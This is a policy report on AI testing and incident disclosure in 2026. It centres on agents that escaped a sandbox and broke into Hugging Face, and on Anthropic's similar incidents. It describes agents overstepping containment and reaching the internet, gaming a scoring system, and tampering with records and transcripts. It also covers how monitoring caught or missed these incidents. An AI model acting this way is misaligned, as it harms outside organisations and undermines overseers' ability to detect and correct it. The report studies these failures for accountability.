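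The exercise mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew about its models. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings on misuse and sycophancy matched its existing research priorities, and that it had seen the strength of its reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, in its own tests. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results but did not specify which were new to it. Both companies reported improvements in newer models, OpenAI in GPT-5 and Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.1. The exercise covered neither model, so these claims rested on each company's tests of its own product.

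A rival has the skill to find flaws in a developer's models and a commercial reason to look for them, but developers are less willing to share secrets with a rival than with other outsiders. Anthropic could not run any test that needed OpenAI's private reasoning text. Both companies later shared private reasoning text with METR, which doesn't sell models.

The two companies drew different conclusions about repeating the exercise. OpenAI said it was critical that laboratories keep holding each other accountable. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to be a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use could reach more developers. Neither company appears to have published a second round.

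### Access before release in 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, created another route for government testing. Under it, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also help choose those partners, which would get the model early to strengthen their defences.

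The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence or approval process. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could give the government a few days and still take part. An earlier version would have set a range of 14 to 90 days, according to TechYes, citing The New York Times. TechYes describes the final period as 30 days before public release, but the order counts back from the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier.

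The order created a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would work together to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. This could help people outside the companies. It would also fill part of a gap in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which doesn't include warning the owners of vulnerable software among the permitted uses of shared information.

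Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House declared the testing framework final on August 3 but did not release the document or say what it would measure or when companies would start using it. More than five weeks later, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking abilities, but they don't apply to a list of participating companies or an explanation of what happens when a model does badly.

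In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that a senior official told Politico the White House wanted to secure US systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations had it. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence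 of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

AISI could lose access to a model because a third party objected, even when its relations with the developer were good. Such a loss makes it harder to find problems early, since AISI had spent months learning how the companies' safeguards worked and its American counterpart was poorly equipped to take over. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being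 closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would make testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, or a substantially modified version, before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned uses. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This exception would protect companies from government delays, but it would also let untested models through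 if the NSA had too few staff.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to be embedded in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

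A government tester who receives a model a few weeks before release has little chance to see how the company has already been using it internally. An evaluator embedded in the company all year could watch agents write code and run experiments, and could return to a doubtful result, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. INPO's nuclear inspectors had a similar advantage over examiners who relied on documents.

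A utility that left INPO risked its insurance and the attention of a regulator that could close its plants. The AI companies' pledges carry no comparable risk. The Associated Press points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if the company pays nothing. The value of the pledges will depend on whether evaluators can choose what to examine, publish without the company's approval, and tell a regulator when a company ends the arrangement.

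Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role is left for government testing if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. A government institute knows more about weapons and foreign intelligence services, while an embedded evaluator would be better placed to notice a company ignoring its own rules. Some proposals would give part of the work to a new standards authority instead.

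### What the tests leave out

Most of this testing concerns what a model might do before many people use it, or what a determined attacker could make it do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar emphasis in companies' published research. It used 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, to compare the work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities, including Stanford and MIT.

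Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on making models behave as intended and on testing them before release. Attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, invented facts, and copyright. They recommended giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI products, because without it only the companies can study many of these problems.

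Paper counts measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they study. A company could monitor bias or addiction closely and keep the results private, especially if they might be used in a lawsuit. Outsiders would still depend on the company to disclose what it found. The institutes' agreements don't solve this problem, because they concentrate on national security, and the June order covers only hacking abilities.

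Tests before release could identify sycophancy in a model, and data from actual use could then show how many people it affected and whether a fix had worked. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, models sometimes encouraged delusions, but Bowman and colleagues made no claim about how often this happened to real people. OpenAI and Anthropic have records of real conversations that could help answer that question.

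Agents are harder to test than chatbots because an agent can reach a correct result by a dangerous method. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers have to examine every step for serious mistakes, and there is still no standard way of doing this, even for simple tasks. Testing agents also carries its own risks. In a cyber evaluation that began in July 2026, AISI found that models had gone beyond the scope of the test, and it reported this to OpenAI on August 3.

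## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and who discovered them

By the summer of 2026, most of the arrangements described so far were in place. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, California's SB 53 had applied since January, and government institutes were testing the main developers' models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Over the next two months, the public learned of incidents involving other developers, some from earlier in the year. If company participation reveals problems early, it should have done so in these cases.

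### Dates and delays

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Others told privately | Made public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 13–15 by Hugging Face, July 20 by OpenAI | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face's security monitoring |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic's search of its own records |
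| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic's collection of records for METR |
| Tests at Britain's AI Security Institute | From July | By August 3 | August 3 | First week of August | The institute's own testers |
| German website, linked to OpenAI | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | A press report |

The dates for three other incidents are less complete. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May, at least 93 days earlier. An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal dates from June. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that by early September Meta had publicised unauthorised access by its own systems. Mission Local also reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI to the hijacking of the German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

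Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", after the intruder had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face had closed the way in and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose AI model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. The link between OpenAI's agents and the break-in emerged three days later, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and by July 20 staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server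 address in its own investigation. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the activity inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had discovered the break-in itself.

The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and OpenAI recognised on July 20 that they were probably responsible. Its detection delay was nine days, or seven counting from the end of the break-in. The other delays are calculated the same way. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows a range or a limit.

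| Who discovered it | Days from event to discovery | Days from discovery to private notice | Days from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as the victim | 2–4 | Up to 3 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI, on Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three incidents | 85–114 | 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic, January incident | At least 182 | Up to 39 | Up to 39 |

Once OpenAI and Anthropic had found the incidents they disclosed in July, they told people quickly. Most of the delay came earlier, when the evidence was in their records but nobody had recognised it. A stricter deadline for reporting known incidents would have saved a few days in these cases, while better monitoring could have saved weeks or months.

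These figures may flatter the industry, because an incident that a company has kept quiet has no disclosure date. By July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that month that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers did not mean they had had no incidents.

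### The warnings OpenAI already had

The nine-day figure for OpenAI's delay also does not count the signs its staff saw before the break-in. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to, 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability in which agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages through a shared software service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

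On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, after the agents' heavy use had made it fail. They took it offline. The next day, OpenAI told the service's developer, JFrog, about the flaw involved. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter limits and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet on July 8.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". It explains that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance, even though responders had identified it on June 27. FINRA's predecessor similarly failed to bring together evidence of Allen Stanford's fraud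 that was spread across several offices.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring models' written reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, because staff had seen the activity in May and June and the tests had continued.

OpenAI is also addressing that human side by writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour must be escalated and who can stop a test, and by building tools that end a test if the staff on call do not respond. It also removed the shared service from its research systems and shut down the family of models behind most of the activity. It reported the shutdown complete by July 23, but found another running copy and shut that down on July 29.

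OpenAI's training may also have encouraged the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. A forum or regulator could hardly have spotted this, since only OpenAI's staff could see how the training scored the agents.

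While investigating the attack against it, Hugging Face found a different problem, a fault in the safeguards on leading companies' models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with those models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and sent its feedback to the companies. A public account brought the problem to their attention. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access.

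### Whether one disclosure led to others

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding transcripts in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by the end of the next day. On Monday, July 27, it told its testing partner, Irregular, and the three organisations. It published its findings on July 30 and urged other laboratories to check their own records.

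Anthropic's review of its records covered 141,006 test runs. Six had led to unauthorised access, four of them at the same organisation. Two of the three organisations affected had not noticed, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its records.

The AI agents Anthropic used to search the transcripts overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no further incidents, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Cooperating with an outside evaluator therefore exposed an incident that the company's own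 review had missed, although METR did not find it.

Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 led OpenAI to contact it, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search. This is the best evidence from 2026 that openness helps others find problems. The evidence for Meta and Google is weaker. Their incidents became public after Anthropic had asked laboratories to check their records, but the timing does not show that either company searched because of the request.

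Before July, knowing that a model could escape had not been enough to start a search for real incidents. In April, according to KQED, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a closed test system and get in touch from outside. The model did so, then went further than the task required and found a way to the wider internet. One of Anthropic's real incidents happened the same month, but the company did not review its test records for more than two months. OpenAI's case may have been harder to treat as an experiment because it harmed an identifiable outside company.

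Anthropic found its three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were getting out of their test environment, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly, Anthropic would have found its April incident about eight weeks sooner. But a quiet technical warning about an internal test might not have prompted the same search.

The sharing agreement allowed this kind of warning, and its members were the companies most likely to have the same problem. There is no public record of OpenAI using it to give one, or of any industry forum raising an alarm about any of the 2026 incidents. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 18 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, the public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had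 broken into, and government testers. The brief does not list a forum or a compulsory report to a regulator as a source.

If Forum members warned each other privately, the warnings did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in or lead Anthropic to find its earlier incidents before July 24.

The British institute's case is the clearest example of a formal arrangement finding a problem quickly, although the institute's own test caused the problem. Its tests began in July, and at most 33 days later, on August 3, its staff told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the task. The models came from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and their activity had been aimed at real people and organisations. The institute published its findings the same week.

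### What METR and Redwood could and could not see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. The two organizations published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

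METR had already set out what a full investigation of such an incident should cover. The Decoder reports that this includes tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which METR thought could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI was much narrower. It dealt with seven agreed questions:

1. Which models were involved, and were they in use or only being tested?
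2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they write down?
5. Did they take steps to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It also limited the period under investigation to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read came from July 7 or later. They did not examine the signs from May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, or how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI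 published its own account in a technical report on the same day as the investigators' report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to check it.

Despite those limits, they worked with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. The transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity in that period. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

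The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to a hacking test. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them. In their written reasoning, the reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Better protection of the answers would not have removed this motive.

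OpenAI chose which data the investigators saw. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators objected in their drafts that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model that did most of the hacking.

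The investigators also could not be sure the records were intact. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted as experiments, although the ones the investigators found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board's data on July 20, after agents had gained control of the cluster that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

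Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. METR found several errors in its analysis and worried that it described the behaviour of the agents in the transcripts too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

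OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from a general description of the terms. The private report quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public one to protect its intellectual property. METR states that the public report notes any omission important to its conclusions. It also admits that its drafting and editing were influenced by its dependence on good relations with companies and by the concern that a harsh report could discourage them from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

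Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. OpenAI did not answer her question about them. The report also contains less technical evidence than the account Hugging Face had published on July 29.

### Why the law did not require a report in California

At a state assembly committee hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been hurt, and the law excludes some behaviour during safety evaluations, which OpenAI was running at the time.

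The officials' reading is easier to dispute on the exclusion than on the harm threshold. SB 53's clause on deceptive models exempts only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, and did not intend the agents to tamper with records or break into another company. But the clause also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool people, and most of the agents' concealment was aimed at the automated scoring system. The officials' reading is therefore defensible, although Snow gave it 16 days before the investigators published their findings.

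Under a duty to report, the state would not have learned of the July break-in much sooner than the public did. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, so a deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It mattered more that the law did not require companies to report near misses. If it had required a report of the unauthorised internet access that staff saw around May 26, the state would have heard by about June 10, a month before the break-in. Officials might not have understood its importance, but they could have asked why the tests were continuing.

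State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks his earlier one, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting duty, since SB 1047 did not make that duty depend on injury. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate instead.

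The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Companies judge for themselves whether an incident qualifies, and the state has little way of learning about one they decide not to report.

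Other officials used their general powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. These measures can force a company to hand over evidence, but they begin only after someone makes the incident public.

### What the European rules required

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the code of practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have fallen on July 25. GovAI does not give the date of the notice, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

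It is also unclear how far the duty applied. The Next Web points out that the Act's obligations begin when a company places a model on the market. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for about 5% of the activity by Greenblatt's estimate. If OpenAI had been testing only the unreleased model, it could have argued that it owed Europe no report.

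Even where the duty to report applies, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with each other. The AI Office could have had a full account of the Hugging Face incident without Anthropic learning anything from it.

### GovAI's proposals

Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief recommends seven changes to the American and European rules. Two would extend what companies must report to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Together, they would cover both the break-in and the signs OpenAI saw in May and June.

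The Frontier Model Forum objects that compulsory near-miss reporting would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and the objection has some merit here. OpenAI reviewed millions of test and training runs after the incident, and models often try things they should not. But a narrow reporting rule would prevent most trivial reports. If a company had to report only when an agent reached the internet or an outside system without permission, the three warnings OpenAI has described would have led to a handful of reports at most. A harder problem is that someone at the company must first recognise what has happened. On June 27 the staff who investigated the alert did not think it justified stopping a test, so they might not have thought it justified a report either.

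GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must keep. Independent investigations would take the choice of questions and dates away from OpenAI. The data rules respond to gaps like those METR found, such as transcripts that broke off early and actions with no recorded time. The main obstacle is a shortage of investigators. METR and Redwood provided three people for six days, and they needed OpenAI's model to read the evidence. To investigate without depending on the company's generosity, a regulator would have to find people with the same skills and pay for the computing itself.

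More reliable identification of agents would let a victim work out whose system had attacked it. Hugging Face did not know for at least five days, and learned when OpenAI contacted it. An identifying mark would help most with accidents, because a criminal would remove it. The mark could also fail in an accident, since OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own activity.

GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. These would resemble aviation's protections for pilots who report near misses, but they would protect large companies that may have ignored their own alerts, rather than individuals who could lose a licence. A safe harbour would keep the incentive to report and leave victims free to sue if it covered only regulators' fines for incidents that the company reports before others discover them. OpenAI would not have qualified for the Hugging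 Face incident, because Hugging Face published first.

GovAI's last recommendation is to require developers to plan repairs, check whether they make them, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's report lists many planned repairs, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to judge them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, would go further and make companies publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did, so that outsiders could check a company's account. Such records could contain trade secrets and instructions useful to attackers, so full publication would probably be too broad. Giving them to a regulator or an accredited investigator would serve much of the same purpose.

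### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Some companies prefer a voluntary system. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The chipmaker Nvidia leads the alliance, which includes more than 120 technology organisations. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, argued that companies usually investigate such incidents internally, so others never learn from them.

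The draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to any organisation affected, and joint analysis of every part of the system that failed, including the people running it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* adds that no single company would control the findings, and that SAFE could publish tests and detection rules for anyone to use. The proposal would fill two of the gaps in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which is open only to the Forum's six members and does not list warning victims among the permitted uses of shared information.

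Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part. He argues that a software flaw has a patch and an identifying number that security teams can look up, but an agent that tries and fails to cross a boundary leaves nothing for anyone else to find. The events at OpenAI support his view. Other developers could have learned what to look for from its agents' behaviour in May, when no outside company had reported any damage.

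Companies would decide for themselves what to submit, and nothing would automatically go to a regulator. The proposal's backers want to focus on learning and leave out blame and enforcement. Unlike the FAA, SAFE could not waive a penalty in return for a report, so a company's lawyers would have little reason to approve one. Confidentiality is also harder to maintain among more than 120 organisations than among six, so the developers with the most sensitive findings may hold back.

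SAFE could still complement legal duties. Companies would report serious cases to the authorities and use SAFE to work out with others why an agent had misbehaved and how to detect the same behaviour elsewhere. In August its backers had only a draft and an open invitation to help write the guidelines. The events of May to July suggest that they should spend some of that effort on getting warnings from engineers to the people who can stop a test, since OpenAI's staff knew without another company telling them that their agents had reached the internet.

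## The planned industry standards authority and the White House accord

SAFE's backers left enforcement out of their plan. Other proposals in 2026 would have given the AI industry its own regulator, like FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. By early December there was no public sign that such a regulator had started work, but six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

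### From an April article to a stalled White House draft

Thomas proposed the idea in April in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, his online summary of the article, argues that competition stops AI companies from investing enough in safety. A self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision could make precautions compulsory, such as letting experts attack a model before its release. The Lawfare article noted that every major frontier developer except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so part of the structure existed.

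In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal rules. According to Thomas, Google adopted the FINRA structure, while OpenAI wanted to build on the expertise of CAISI, the government's testing centre. Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models only if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

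The idea gained an influential supporter on July 14, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, to test the most capable models before release. The month before, the US government had used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and said he hoped the new body would be running by the end of the year.

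The heads of the other two companies also wanted regulation but disagreed about who should have the final say. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block a release from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

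Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator like FINRA that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that it was unclear what tests the plan would require or how the government would fund the regulator.

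The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Unnamed sources in The Information's September report on the companies' plans gave two explanations. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, instead attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, since the executives' opposition may have cost the draft support among officials. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

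### What the companies have confirmed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation between governments. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported a slowdown. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Huang said predictions of human extinction were "not grounded on science".

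On September 15 OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources said that the three companies had begun discussing the idea before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Unnamed sources also said that the body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and that the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

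Unnamed sources also mentioned possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not yet contacted some of the others, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

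There were no public reports of a launch by early December, but the companies' reported timetable ran into 2027, so they had not necessarily abandoned the plan.

### How the authority could help to find problems

The authority would reportedly have four functions, and each would help with a different part of early detection. To detect a problem early, a developer has to see it, tell others who can recognise it, and get somebody to act.

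Supporting outside tests of models before release would help people see problems. CAISI already runs some of these tests, but members of the companies' working group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add more. They had not decided whether the authority should do any testing itself. Prerelease tests would probably have missed the danger in July, because an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. Thomas would therefore also require safety evaluations of models that developers use only internally.

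Rules on reporting safety and security incidents would help companies warn others. It is unclear from accounts of the plan who would receive the reports or whether companies would have to report near misses. If reports went only to member companies, a victim or a hospital would be no better off than under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Thomas suggests a more direct route, in which each developer would appoint safety officers who would form a committee across companies and could take emerging risks straight to the regulator's board. An officer with a duty to pass on warning signs might have helped at OpenAI before the July break-in, if the staff who saw the signs had told the officer.

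The authority would also turn companies' voluntary promises into specific, measurable practices. This would help outsiders recognise when a company had failed to keep a promise, which the vague wording of the 2023 White House commitments made difficult. But the same companies would decide what counted as keeping the promises, and could choose standards they already met.

Finally, the authority would set qualifications for auditors and approve those who meet them. Auditors can find problems that a company has missed, and approval could give others reason to trust their findings. Strict qualifications would leave very few auditors, since people with the necessary skills are already scarce, but loose ones would let a company choose an auditor who was unlikely to find much.

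None of these functions alone would make a company fix a fault. The reported list also omits monitoring after release, which the Cato Institute includes in its description of how an AI self-regulator could work. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would work with the regulator to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release.

### Penalties and independence in the two designs

The companies' September plan came from Hassabis's proposal but dropped its federal supervision:

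| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Reported plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Federal oversight, with agencies and national laboratories helping to test for security risks | No government oversight |
| Participation | Voluntary at first, later compulsory for the US market | Membership rules undecided |
| Tests before release | Review for up to 30 days | Support for outside tests, possibly its own tests too |
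| Penalty | Once tests are compulsory, a model that fails cannot be deployed in the US | Not announced |
| Board | Majority independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Not announced |
| Which models | Those above benchmark thresholds, from any country, open or closed | Thresholds to be set by the authority; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |

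Exclusion from the American market would be a severe penalty, but Hassabis did not explain how the regulator would impose it. Thomas notes that the supervised proposals generally did not describe who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding. In his own design, staff would examine companies and try to settle disputes, and a company could appeal to the board, then the government supervisor, then a federal court. The regulator could order extra tests or stricter monitoring, and the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. If the regulator did not write a rule the supervisor requested, the supervisor could write it.

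The September authority would have no supervisor to do this. It could presumably expel a member or withdraw its approval of an auditor, but expulsion would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

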